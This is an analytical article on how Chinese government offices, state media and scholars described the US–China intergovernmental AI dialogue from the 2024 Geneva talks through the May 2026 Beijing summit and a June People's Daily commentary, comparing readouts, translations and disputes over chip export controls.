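# China's official account of the US–China government dialogue on AI

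## Before May 2026: who speaks for China on AI, and what had been said

The US–China AI dialogue is a series of talks on artificial intelligence between the two governments. At their Beijing summit in May 2026, Presidents Xi Jinping and Donald Trump agreed to hold the dialogue, and the two governments formally established it that September. Its only predecessor was one round of talks in Geneva in May 2024, under President Joe Biden. The talks are private, so the public learns about them mainly from what each government publishes afterwards, and their accounts of the same meeting often differ. Several Chinese offices publish accounts, and some carry more weight than others.

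### Who issues official statements

The most authoritative Chinese text is the readout of a leaders' meeting. A readout is a government's own published summary, which the other side has not necessarily approved. When Xi meets a foreign president, the Foreign Ministry publishes China's readout, and lower officials then refer to it as the "consensus" they are carrying out.

The Chinese government comments on current events through the Foreign Ministry's regular press conference in Beijing, where a spokesperson answers reporters' questions. How informative an answer is depends on whether the ministry has prepared a position. On 7 May 2026, a week before the summit, Reuters asked who would lead AI talks for China. The spokesperson, Lin Jian, had "no information to offer at the moment", according to the ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on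 May 7, 2026*. The next day a Chinese broadcaster, Shenzhen TV, asked Lin about a magazine's list of influential AI companies, three of them Chinese. Lin gave a polished answer, published in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on May 8, 2026*. He credited "self-reliant innovation", praised China's open-source models and warned that "those who try to fence out others will only end up isolating themselves."

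The second answer states policy, while the first contains almost no information. Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026) nonetheless argued that Lin's restraint implied AI was a key item for both diplomatic teams. AI did come up, but Lin's reply is poor evidence that it would, because on 8 May Lin used almost the same words when a Japanese reporter asked about the date and topics of the whole summit.

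The Foreign Ministry refers some questions to other departments. When a reporter asked about trade talks in Seoul, another spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, pointed to "the department responsible", according to *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on May 11, 2026*. On trade and export controls, that department is normally the Commerce Ministry, whose statements on those subjects count for more. This division of responsibility matters for AI because a Foreign Ministry spokesperson was answering questions about talks that mostly economic officials were preparing. The Decoder's *The US and China are considering formal talks on AI*, citing the Wall Street Journal, named Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent for Washington and Vice Finance Minister Liao Min for Beijing.

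China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, also speaks for the government, mostly to Americans and in freer language. Before the summit, Xie called for a "race to the top" on safety and said the two countries should "check brakes before setting off", according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, in the newsletter AI Safety in China. The embassy could be more forthcoming than the ministry at home. On the same days that Lin had nothing to offer, the embassy's spokesperson, Liu Pengyu, said China was ready to communicate about reducing AI risks, according to Digital Watch's *US and China reportedly weigh AI risk talks ahead of leaders' summit*.

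Xinhua, the state news agency, relays official decisions nearly word for word. It also publishes commentaries, as does the People's Daily, the official newspaper of the Communist Party. A spokesperson's prepared answer is the government's position on that day, and other governments can hold the ministry to it. A commentary argues a case at length, often in sharper language, and shows what the Party wants readers to think without committing any ministry to it. After the Geneva talks in 2024, for example, the Global Times, a tabloid that the People's Daily group owns, reported the ministry's even-tempered account in *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024). Above that account, it put a line from unnamed experts blaming "US hegemony", a phrase the ministry had not used, for undermining cooperation.

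Chinese university scholars rank lower still. Their views help shape the domestic debate, as AI Safety in China notes, but are not government policy.

### The Geneva talks of May 2024

Xi and Biden agreed in November 2023, at Woodside near San Francisco, to have government experts discuss the risks of advanced AI. The experts met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Yang Tao, head of the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, chaired for China. Seth Center of the State Department and Tarun Chhabra of the White House National Security Council chaired for the United States. Both governments gave the same list of Chinese participants, which included the Foreign Ministry, the Ministry of Science and Technology, the National Development and Reform Commission (the state planning agency), the Cyberspace Administration, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, and the Communist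 Party's central foreign affairs office.

In the American readout, the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024), Watson called the discussion "candid and constructive" and said the two sides had compared their approaches to AI safety. She added that the United States had raised concerns over "the misuse of AI, including by the PRC", but did not specify the misuse. The Chinese readout, translated in *China's readout of the first Sino-U.S. intergovernmental dialogue on AI* by Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, described the exchange as in-depth, professional and constructive. The ministry wrote that China wanted the United Nations to play the leading role in governing AI, and that its delegation had taken "a stern stance on the U.S. restrictions and pressure" in the field. Neither government mentioned the other's complaint.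 They issued no joint statement, and the meeting produced no concrete decisions or deliverables, according to China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024).

Later accounts suggest that the two delegations came with different aims. Four attendees told the Los Angeles Times, for *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), that the Chinese side treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls, the US limits on selling advanced chips to China. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, similarly writes that Washington sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while Beijing sent foreign policy specialists who wanted the controls lifted. According to The Decoder, Rush Doshi, who led the negotiations for Biden, says Beijing limited what the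 talks could do by sending its Foreign Ministry rather than a technical agency.

Taken literally, that is wrong, since four bodies with technical or industrial duties sat in the Chinese delegation. Doshi's argument about who was in charge is stronger. In *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, Geopolitechs interprets the North America department's lead role as a sign that Beijing saw the talks as one way to support the wider relationship, much as it had seen climate talks. The Chinese readout fits this interpretation, since it closes with a promise to carry out what the presidents had agreed in San Francisco and mentions no particular danger from AI. But the American statement is hardly more specific, so the published texts alone are not enough to determine which side was less interested in the technical questions.

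The line about the United Nations comes from an older Chinese policy, the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023. Its stated aim, as quoted in The Diplomat's *Striking a Balance* (2024), is to make AI "more secure, reliable, controllable, and equitable". It proposes that governments test and assess AI systems according to their risk, that developing countries get a larger say in the rules, and that states discuss, within the UN, a new international body to govern AI. It also opposes exclusive groups of countries and one-sided measures that cut others off from the AI supply chain. That last point is aimed at American export controls, though the Initiative does not name them. It is a declaration of principles and does not bind any country, including China. It is useful in talks with Washington because a Chinese official who calls for fair global governance of AI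 is also objecting to the chip rules.

### The Lima statement, and why no second round followed

In August 2024 Foreign Minister Wang Yi and Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, agreed to hold a second round of AI talks "at an appropriate time", in the words of the Chinese readout, *Wang Yi and U.S. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan Hold Strategic Communication* (2024).

Xi and Biden got further than their officials when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024, where they affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Sullivan told reporters the same day that the two countries had never made this statement before, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). The statement was the only substantive result of US–China AI diplomacy under Biden.

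It is also a narrow result. Each government published the sentence in its own readout, but the sentence does not mention AI and is linked to it only by appearing in a paragraph about AI. Xinhua's short report, *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024), made the link explicit by referring to human control "instead of AI". The Los Angeles Times later described a promise to keep AI out of nuclear command and control altogether. That goes well beyond the text, because command and control also includes communications and the handling of warnings, and the presidents spoke only of the final decision. In *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, Sun (2026), writing from Tsinghua University in Beijing, calls a complete ban on AI in those systems unrealistic and wants the two countries to work out more detailed red lines. The readouts do not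 define human control or provide any way to check it.

The Lima texts also show that Beijing can give a commitment less prominence by leaving it out of the main readout. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), the leaders also agreed on the need to address the risks of AI systems and improve their safety, and on the need for prudence in developing military AI. Neither point is in the main Chinese readout, which the newsletter Pekingnology set beside the American one in *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima*. The Chinese text does include the sentence on nuclear weapons, along with international cooperation and AI "for good and for all". Beijing did accept the points about risk and military prudence, but they appear in a longer companion text by the ministry's spokesperson, *An Overview of the Meeting Between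 Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024).

The second round never took place. Sullivan says the incoming Trump team was advised to take up the dialogue but showed little interest. "The Trump administration's view was just far more laissez-faire," he told the Los Angeles Times. This is a political opponent's recollection, but others describe the same change. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), from the US government's Sandia National Laboratories, reported a new emphasis on innovation and a likely move away from multilateral governance. The scholars at Fudan University also date the lapse to Trump's return. But his return cannot explain why no round was held between August 2024 and January 2025, when Biden was still in office. Part of the reason may be that Beijing felt less urgency. Sullivan thought that Xi and Wang believed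 in the talks but considered them much less urgent than the Americans did.

Xi and Trump named AI as a field for cooperation when they met in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025, according to Fudan University. No AI talks followed that winter.

### What the chip controls restrict

The two governments kept bargaining over AI in this period, though Geopolitechs says the bargaining was mainly about chips and computing power. US chip export controls require companies to get a government licence to sell China certain advanced AI chips or the equipment for making them. Developers need very large numbers of these chips to train a leading model, so a country short of them has to train fewer or smaller models. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the policy in part to "compute governance", the idea that governments can best control AI through computing power. In Lima, Biden said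 the official aim was to stop American technology from undermining national security "without unduly limiting trade and investment". Xi replied that "small yard, high fences" was no way for a major country to behave, which New Hampshire Public Radio (2024) took as a direct reference to the controls. American officials had coined the phrase to describe tight restrictions on a narrow set of technologies, and Chinese officials repeat it as a criticism.

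The controls were still in force in spring 2026, but in January the US Commerce Department had begun to judge sales of chips in the class of Nvidia's H200 case by case instead of presuming refusal. Zhang (2026), of the University of Technology Sydney, calls the policy's results mixed, since Chinese firms paid more and had less access to the best hardware, but Beijing put more effort into replacing it. By May China was itself restricting imports of American chips, according to Trivium China's *Chip export controls absent from China-US summit* (2026). A Chinese protest against the controls in 2026 is therefore not simply a request to buy more chips.

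### The quarrels of April 2026

On 23 April, three weeks before the summit, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal agencies a memo accusing foreign entities "principally based in China" of industrial-scale campaigns to "distill" American AI models, as PBS News reported in *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* (2026). To distil a model such as Claude or Gemini, a developer asks it millions of questions and trains another model on the answers. The memo also described proxy accounts that hide who is asking, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). American companies had already made similar accusations. OpenAI accused the Chinese developer DeepSeek in February, and Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI of using 24,000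 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation* reports both accusations.

According to that headline and several others, the White House accused China, and Axios wrote of "China-backed actors". Kratsios's wording was more careful. The Los Angeles Times pointed out that his memo did not accuse Beijing of endorsing the practice, which left Trump room to visit. The memo also imposed no penalties. Kratsios promised that the government would share information with American companies and coordinate their defences, while a separate bill, which a House committee had advanced the day before, would authorise sanctions, as Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* explains.

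On 27 April, four days after the memo, China's National Development and Reform Commission stopped a transfer of technology by prohibiting Meta's purchase of Manus and telling the parties to withdraw. Manus makes an AI agent (a program that carries out whole tasks, such as writing software or researching a market), and Meta had agreed to pay about $2 billion for the company (Crellin 2026, *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus*). Manus had moved its headquarters and core team to Singapore, but its engineers had developed the early code in Beijing and Wuhan. The Commerce Ministry had announced an assessment of the deal on 8 January, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Foreign Investment Security Review Mechanism prohibited Meta's acquisition of Manus*.

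The order was one line long and did not name Meta, as ABC News noted in *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus*. Xinhua reported it in *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026) and gave no reason beyond "laws and regulations". Other explanations come from outside the government. Zhang cites reports that officials classed part of the agent's ability to interpret language as a "key technology", which needs approval before it leaves the country. Zhou, a lawyer in Beijing, writes in *The Meta-Manus deal* (2026) that the order is probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign takeover in China's AI sector under security rules from 2021.

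The Manus order is in tension with what Xi had told Biden in Lima, that countries should not overstretch national security to hold others back. The planning agency had used a security review to keep AI technology in China, and had published no reasoning that anyone could check. Beijing could answer, with some justification, that keeping one company is a much smaller matter than denying a whole country chips. On 30 April US regulators tightened their restrictions on electronics-testing laboratories in mainland China and Hong Kong, and Beijing protested sharply, as Zhang records. Trump's visit began on 13 May.

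## May 2026: Beijing confirms the dialogue, and Washington describes it differently

### From the summit to the announcement

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs had announced the visit as the first by an American president in almost nine years. American officials spoke about AI talks before the ministry did. After the first day of meetings, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that "the two A.I. superpowers are going to start talking", according to a transcript in Geopolitechs. The Foreign Ministry confirmed this on 19 May.

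The foreign ministry had had earlier chances to address the subject. On 15 May TV Asahi, a Japanese broadcaster, asked spokesperson Guo Jiakun what the presidents' talks had produced on AI and how the two countries planned to cooperate. Guo replied that all parties should promote the "open and inclusive development of AI for good and for all", according to the ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on May 15, 2026*. This is a stock line of Chinese policy and answers neither part of the question. When The New York Times asked whether the leaders had discussed export controls on chips, Guo said only that China had repeatedly made its "principled position" clear.

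Guo treated AI like most of the other things that the Americans said they had obtained, which limits how much can be read into his response. At the same briefing he also declined to confirm that China had agreed to buy 200 Boeing jets, as Trump had said, or that it had agreed to help reopen the Strait of Hormuz, as the White House had said.

The White House published a fact sheet on the visit on 17 May, and China's state television, CCTV, asked Guo about it the next day. *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on May 18, 2026* records his reply, which listed the areas in which the presidents had planned further dialogue and cooperation: diplomacy, trade, military contacts, law enforcement "and other fields". Guo did not name AI, though the "other fields" may have included it. AI Safety in China reported that Bessent, by contrast, called the coming talks on "AI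 protocols" one of the visit's three "most important achievements", along with those on trade and investment. Bessent was also expected to lead the AI talks for Washington, so he had a reason to emphasize their importance.

### Guo's answer of 19 May

On 19 May, a CCTV reporter said the two sides had "reportedly discussed AI regulation and agreed to have dialogue and cooperation" and asked Guo for comment. Guo replied in two sentences, according to the ministry's English transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on May 19, 2026*. He said that China and the United States, "as two leading AI powers", need to work together on the technology, and that during Trump's visit the presidents had "constructive exchanges on AI" and agreed to launch a dialogue between their governments.

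Only the second sentence reports something the presidents did. The first is China's opinion of what the two countries should do, and Guo did not say that Trump shared it. News reports that combined the two sentences made the agreement sound broader than it was.

The phrase about two leading powers puts China level with the United States, much as Bessent's "two A.I. superpowers" does, although he went on to rank them. The phrase about leading powers is also in slight tension with Beijing's usual argument that developing countries need a larger say in AI rules. Guo addressed this by presenting other countries as beneficiaries, saying the two powers should make sure that AI contributes to "the common welfare of the international community".

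When CCTV asked about regulation, Guo said the two countries should "promote the development and improve the governance of AI", which widened the subject and put development first. In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, Beijing had already objected to measures that cut countries off from the AI supply chain. A dialogue that covers development therefore gives Chinese negotiators more room to bring up chips than one about safety alone.

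"Constructive exchanges" describes the mood of a conversation, not its content. Both governments had called the 2024 Geneva talks "constructive" even though each side criticised the other there.

The only commitment in Guo's answer was the agreement to hold talks. CCTV had said "dialogue and cooperation", and Guo confirmed only the dialogue. He also specified that it would be between governments, which distinguished it from the unofficial talks that had been going on for years. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy and the Brookings Institution in Washington have run meetings of experts on AI since October 2019, according to the center's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). Participants in such meetings, which diplomats call "Track 2", can speak freely but cannot commit a government to anything.

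The ministry's answer on AI gave little detail, but it plainly confirmed that an agreement existed. This is significant because the ministry often avoided confirming stories and was willing to deny them outright. On 18 May, CCTV asked Guo to confirm the White House's claim that both presidents wanted North Korea to give up its nuclear weapons, and he replied that China's policy had not changed. On 19 May, Bloomberg asked about a newspaper report that the Chinese side had told the Americans that Vladimir Putin might regret invading Ukraine, and Guo called it "completely false".

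### "Hold", "launch" or "resume"

English versions of Guo's answer differ, partly because state media did not wait for the ministry's translation. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), timestamped 17:16, reports that the presidents agreed to "hold dialogue". *China and US agree to launch intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), from CGTN, state television's international arm, followed at 18:06 and uses "launch" in the headline but "hold" in the text. The ministry's English transcript, timestamped 19:25, uses "launch".

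Both English verbs probably translate the same Chinese verb, *kaizhan* (开展), which means to carry out an activity or get it under way. 每经网's *外交部：愿同美方通过人工智能政府间对话等渠道保持沟通* (2026), on the website of the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily, links to a 19 May headline that uses it, "外交部：中美同意开展人工智能政府间对话". "Launch" suggests a fresh start, but *kaizhan* can describe something new or something that has been tried before.

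Other differences matter less. Geopolitechs and *China US should work together to promote AI development governance*, in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, have "constructive discussions" where the ministry has "exchanges". "Discussions" hints at a more detailed conversation than Guo claimed. The ministry's transcript says AI should contribute to "social progress", CGTN has "human progress", and Xinhua has "the progress of human civilization". Geopolitechs also has "human civilization", as does the Tsinghua center's text from August, which repeats Guo's answer almost clause by clause. Guo therefore probably spoke of human civilization, and the ministry's translators changed the phrase. Xinhua also reversed his two sentences, putting the agreement before the opinion, so readers can easily take the opinion as part of the agreement.

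Some Chinese institutes use a third verb. *Can AI Dialogue Rebuild Trust?* (2026), the Center for International Security and Strategy's introduction to a podcast, said on 26 May that the leaders had agreed to "resume" governmental dialogue. Fudan University posted the same episode with a different introduction, in which the center wrote that the leaders "agreed to launch" a dialogue and, in the next sentence, asked about its "resumption". Xiao Qian, the podcast's host and the center's deputy director, was still mixing the terms in September. The Chinese translation of Xiao's Foreign Policy article, *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* (2026), has *qidong* (启动, "start") in one paragraph and *chongqi* (重启, "restart") in the next.

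The case for "resume" rests on how Beijing described the 2024 Geneva talks. A CGTN report on the Chinese government's website was headed *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), and a first meeting implies a series. Fudan's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance argues explicitly in *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) that Geneva formally established the mechanism, which later came to a standstill. On that view, the presidents restarted an existing dialogue.

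The choice of verb matters somewhat in practice. If the dialogue continues the old one, China can treat the Geneva agenda as carried over, including its own demand for a leading UN role and its protest against American restrictions. If the dialogue is new, both sides start with an empty agenda, and Trump need not present it as a continuation of Biden's policy. The ministry's wording on 19 May left both readings open. The Fudan center writes that the two countries "confirmed" a resumption and then quotes the ministry saying "launch".

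### What Guo left out

Guo gave no date, place or agenda for the talks, and did not name a lead ministry on either side or indicate how senior the delegates would be. Bessent suggested that talks could start "within the next four to eight weeks". AI Safety in China noted that the Chinese side had not confirmed this. Counting from late May, Bessent's timeline meant July at the latest, but the first talks did not take place until September.

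The choice of lead ministry mattered because the Foreign Ministry had led the Geneva talks, while press reports before the summit had named economic officials for the new ones. According to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, the Treasury ended up speaking for Washington on AI because the countries' trade teams had been discussing the subject before the summit and because David Sacks, the White House's AI and cryptocurrency adviser, had moved to a part-time advisory role in March. Guo did not confirm that Beijing would also send economic officials.

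Guo also did not mention any danger from AI on 19 May, or use the word "risk". CGTN's report of the 2024 Geneva meeting had at least said that the two sides exchanged views on "the risks of AI", though it did not list them. Chinese experts were concerned about such risks. AI Safety in China describes an essay of 13 May from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, one of the country's oldest foreign policy institutes, which warned that losing control of AI could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises. Just before the summit, the People's Daily, the Party's newspaper, had called AI safety risks "increasingly apparent".

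Guo's announcement of the talks also left out the leading role of the UN and the American restrictions, both themes of the Geneva readout. He had not dropped the objection to the chip controls, since he had referred to China's "principled position" on them four days before.

Both sides had reason to play down chips at the time. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer told Bloomberg TV on 14 May that export controls were "not a major topic of discussion". According to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, Trump said the next day that the issue "didn't come up", then that it "did come up" and that "something could happen on that". During the summit, Reuters reported that the US Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 Nvidia H200 chips each. As of 25 May, Nvidia had not delivered any. Trump blamed Beijing, saying it had not approved the purchases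 "because they chose not to" and because it wanted to develop its own chips.

The Fudan center objects that Trump's explanation mistakes an effect for a cause. Under American rules from January, the US government takes a share of the revenue from each sale, and the chips must pass through the United States for testing, which raises Chinese fears of tampering. These are real obstacles, but the center's own figures also partly support Trump's explanation. Chinese-made AI accelerators made up more than 41 percent of shipments in China in 2025, and the center describes Beijing as cautious about relying on foreign supplies for essential computing. It calls the chip issue the most "readily verifiable test" of each side's sincerity in the AI dialogue. Guo's answer does not indicate whether the dialogue would cover chips.

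### Bessent's protocol and Trump's doubts

Bessent gave most of the detail that Guo withheld. In the CNBC interview he said the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices for AI, to "make sure non-state actors don't get ahold of these models". By non-state actors he meant groups such as terrorists and criminals. He later described the talks as "aimed at halting proliferation" of powerful models to such groups. The term "proliferation" usually refers to the spread of nuclear weapons.

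A protocol of this kind would have the two governments cooperate against third parties without restricting their own conduct. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance sees this as the protocol's appeal, because it shifts the discussion from military rivalry to a threat that both governments accept. Xiao Qian had made a similar suggestion on 12 May, according to AI Safety in China. Xiao called a sweeping framework for cooperation "unrealistic" and recommended narrow subjects, including the risk that AI would give non-state actors new means of cyber and biological attack.

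Carrying this out would be difficult because several leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone can download and run them. After that, the developer cannot keep the model from a criminal group. The big American companies that Bessent praised mostly keep their best models on their own servers, where they can refuse a customer. A strict rule against letting powerful models spread would therefore demand much more of Chinese companies than of American ones, and Beijing presents open models as one of its contributions to the world. Cai Cuihong, deputy director of the Fudan center, warned on 14 May that security should not become an "all-purpose justification" for restrictions, including those on open-source models. Bessent did not say how the protocol would treat open models.

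He also said the United States could discuss AI with China because "we are in the lead", and suggested that this lead was also why China was interested in guardrails. He described the Chinese as "substantially behind us", though with a very advanced industry. The Fudan center responds with figures from Stanford University's *2026 AI Index Report*. In March 2026 the best American model was only 2.7 percent ahead of the best Chinese one on Arena, a website where users compare models' answers and vote for the better one. American companies released 50 notable models in 2025 and Chinese companies released 30. Private investment in AI, however, was about 23 times as high in the United States.

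"Substantially behind" fairly describes the investment gap but is doubtful as a description of the gap between models, although votes on everyday questions can hide differences that show up in harder work. It is harder to judge whether the American lead persuaded Beijing to talk. Chinese experts had been asking for talks for months, arguing that the risks were shared. Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called in January for the official dialogue to restart, and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic risks at the Munich Security Conference in February. But the institutes' essay of 13 May gives Bessent some support. It cited Anthropic's model Mythos as an example of how fast the risks were growing, and Bessent had cited the same model as an example of a sudden jump in capability. An American advance may well have made the subject more urgent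 in Beijing without making the Chinese government feel that it was negotiating from a weaker position.

Trump was less sure than Bessent that the talks could produce anything. Bret Baier of Fox News asked him whether the two countries might agree on guardrails "so that AI does not go crazy". "That could be. We talked about it," Trump replied, in the transcript Geopolitechs published. He said it was hard to propose guardrails "when we are competing with each other" and that "it does not really work that way too much", but added that "we want to have some guardrails". On the flight home he told reporters that he and Xi had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails".

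These remarks do not directly contradict Bessent, because Trump never ruled guardrails out, and keeping models away from criminals is a more modest goal than getting two rivals to limit their own AI. But Trump spoke of guardrails only as a possibility, while Bessent described a plan. Trump's objection is also serious, because a government that believes it is winning a race has little reason to accept a limit that slows it down, and one that believes it is losing has reason to suspect that the limit is meant to keep it behind. The Tsinghua center's podcast took the opposite view. Its programme notes say the restart of the dialogue signalled that competition and cooperation "are not antagonistic against each other", whereas Guo did not mention competition.

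### What both governments confirmed

The May statements by officials of both countries establish that Xi and Trump discussed AI and that their governments intended to hold talks about it. Guo announced the dialogue formally, in a prepared statement from the ministry's podium, while Trump and Bessent confirmed it in television interviews. According to Geopolitechs, the White House had still not formally announced the dialogue when Guo spoke, and the two Americans had "kind of confirmed it informally".

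Bessent is the only source for the protocol, the focus on non-state actors and the starting date. Trump is the only source for the claims that the presidents discussed guardrails and that Xi was "very surprised" by how well the United States had done in AI. Guo neither confirmed nor denied any of these points, and CCTV had not asked him about them. The Standard reported that Guo was "confirming previous remarks" by Bessent, but Guo confirmed only Bessent's statement that the two sides would talk, not his account of what they would talk about.

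Only Guo said that the talks should serve the development of AI as well as its governance, and only he mentioned a benefit to the whole international community. According to Reuters, Bessent instead said the United States would "put in U.S. best practices and U.S. values" and then "roll those out to the world". Chinese officials would be unlikely to accept that description. The two governments had agreed to meet, but they had not publicly agreed on the purpose of the talks.

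### "A constructive relationship of strategic stability"

The ministry's main headline from the summit was that the presidents had adopted a new vision for the whole relationship, which Guo described on 18 May as "a constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". Arms control specialists use "strategic stability" for a situation in which neither of two nuclear powers could gain by striking first, even in a crisis. The Chinese phrase uses the term much more broadly. To carry out what the presidents had agreed, Guo said, China wanted more dialogue and cooperation and proper handling of "differences and sensitive issues". He did not define the phrase or say how anyone could tell whether a government was keeping to it.

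Guo set out the formula on 18 May and announced the AI dialogue on 19 May, but did not connect the two on either day. The institutes' essay of 13 May, published before the presidents held their talks, had already named AI as a field in which the two countries needed "constructive strategic stability". In June the People's Daily's *Making AI new frontier for China-U.S. cooperation* (2026) mentioned the formula alongside AI, and by 28 September Guo was calling the AI dialogue "integral" to the vision, as reported in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). By then the formula also included the condition that the relationship rest on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity".

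This both protects the AI talks and puts them at risk. As long as Xi wants stable relations with Washington, Chinese officials have a reason to keep the dialogue going even when it produces little. But because the talks are part of the wider relationship, disputes over unrelated issues can also disrupt them. China suspended its climate talks with the United States in August 2022 because Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, had visited Taiwan. The formula also gives Beijing a new argument against the chip controls, which it can call inconsistent with a stable relationship.

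### How analysts read the announcement

Most analysts who wrote about the agreement in May welcomed it but said they did not know what was in it. AI Safety in China called it a promise to end a two-year freeze in direct engagement on AI safety, and said the results would depend partly on the agenda and the participants, which were still unknown. Fudan University's preview of the summit had asked whether the meeting could move from a "procedural breakthrough" to practical cooperation, and Guo had announced only the procedural step.

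The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance was more generous. It said the summit mattered for AI because the two sides shared an understanding of "bottom lines" and kept a dialogue going. The point about dialogue is reasonable, but neither government had published a bottom line on AI in May. The closest thing to one, the sentence on human control of nuclear weapons, dated from Biden's last months. The center also argues that Washington had publicly acknowledged China as an equal competitor for the first time. It relies on Bessent's reference to two superpowers but leaves out his statement, in the same interview, that one of them was substantially behind.

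Cai set out terms on which the Chinese side could accept cooperation. She wanted reciprocal exchanges on matters such as safety incidents and model testing, discussions limited to high-risk subjects, and a process that includes developing countries. On reciprocity, she said China would not let itself be drawn into "frameworks defined unilaterally by the US". Cai was not speaking for the government, but if Bessent meant what he said about American practices and values, the protocol he described is close to what she ruled out.

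## 1 June 2026: the People's Daily commentary on AI as a "new frontier"

On 1 June, thirteen days after Guo confirmed the talks, the People's Daily published a commentary titled 推动人工智能成为中美合作的新疆域. East View Press, which publishes translations from the Chinese press, lists it in English as "Making AI New Frontier for China-US Cooperation". Guo had said briefly that the two countries needed to work together on AI. The commentary argued at length for the talks and for cooperation, and blamed American restrictions on chips, investment and cloud computing for getting in the way.

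"New frontier" (*xin jiangyu*, 新疆域) was already a term of Chinese diplomacy. In Geneva in January 2017, Xi said that countries should turn the deep sea, the polar regions, outer space and the internet into new frontiers for cooperation instead of arenas for rivalry. Most of these are places that no single country owns, and the rules for all of them are unsettled. The newspaper put AI in the same group, although companies and governments own AI systems and the chips that run them.

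### An unsigned piece on page 3

The People's Daily printed the commentary on page 3, one of its main news pages. The online edition gives no author or column name, which makes it harder to judge how authoritative the piece is. The newspaper often signs its commentaries on foreign affairs with a collective pen name to show that its editors are speaking as an institution. In November 2023 it welcomed Xi and Biden's agreement on AI talks under the name Zhong Sheng, which sounds like "voice of China". In July 2026 it used another pen name, Huan Yu Ping (2026), for an article on AI governance, also on page 3. It reserves its most formal statements for editorials, usually on the front page.

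The editors of the Party's newspaper would hardly have contradicted Party policy on a subject that Xi had discussed with Trump two weeks earlier, so the commentary is good evidence of how the Party wanted readers to understand the agreement. It is weaker evidence of what Chinese negotiators would ask for. In the South China Morning Post, Tian's *World does not want ‘AI Iron Curtain’, China’s Communist Party mouthpiece says* (2026) called the commentary one of "Beijing's clearest articulations yet" of how AI fits into relations with Washington. That describes the content fairly, since Guo had said so little, but "Beijing's" gives an unsigned commentary more authority than it has.

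The commentary's first paragraph closely follows Guo's announcement. It uses the same verb, *kaizhan*, for starting the dialogue. It also refers to the progress of "human civilization", which supports the view that the ministry's translators shortened that phrase.

### Shared interests and "healthy" competition

The People's Daily argues that China and the United States, as two major AI powers, have many common interests, the greatest of which is making sure that AI is a force for good and benefits all humanity. As evidence that the two can work together, it notes that each country co-sponsored the other's resolution on AI in the UN General Assembly, and that their experts meet regularly in unofficial talks. It also mentions that Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, repeatedly urged the two countries to cooperate on AI.

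The two UN resolutions, both from 2024, are real but limited evidence, because General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding and countries adopted both without a vote. An interest in AI "for good" is also so broad that any two governments could claim to share it. The People's Daily mentions "risks and challenges" in passing and does not name any. China Daily, the state's English-language newspaper, gave the subject more attention on the same day. *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* (Zhu, 2026) reported experts' calls for immediate action on AI risks.

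Most of the examples in the People's Daily commentary concern business. An ABC reporter rode in a driverless car in Beijing, and a Fox News presenter ordered a sausage from a robot in a convenience store. Nvidia, Microsoft and AMD work with Chinese AI companies. Lenovo and Nvidia launched what they call an AI cloud "gigafactory". The newspaper concludes that cooperation can break down barriers between technologies, markets and industries.

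The commentary uses "cooperation" sometimes to mean trade and joint development and sometimes to mean preventing harm from AI. The newspaper switches between the two without saying so, which weakens its argument against the chip controls. A rule that stops Nvidia from selling its best chips to China obstructs trade in chips, but it doesn't necessarily obstruct an agreement on, say, keeping AI away from terrorists.

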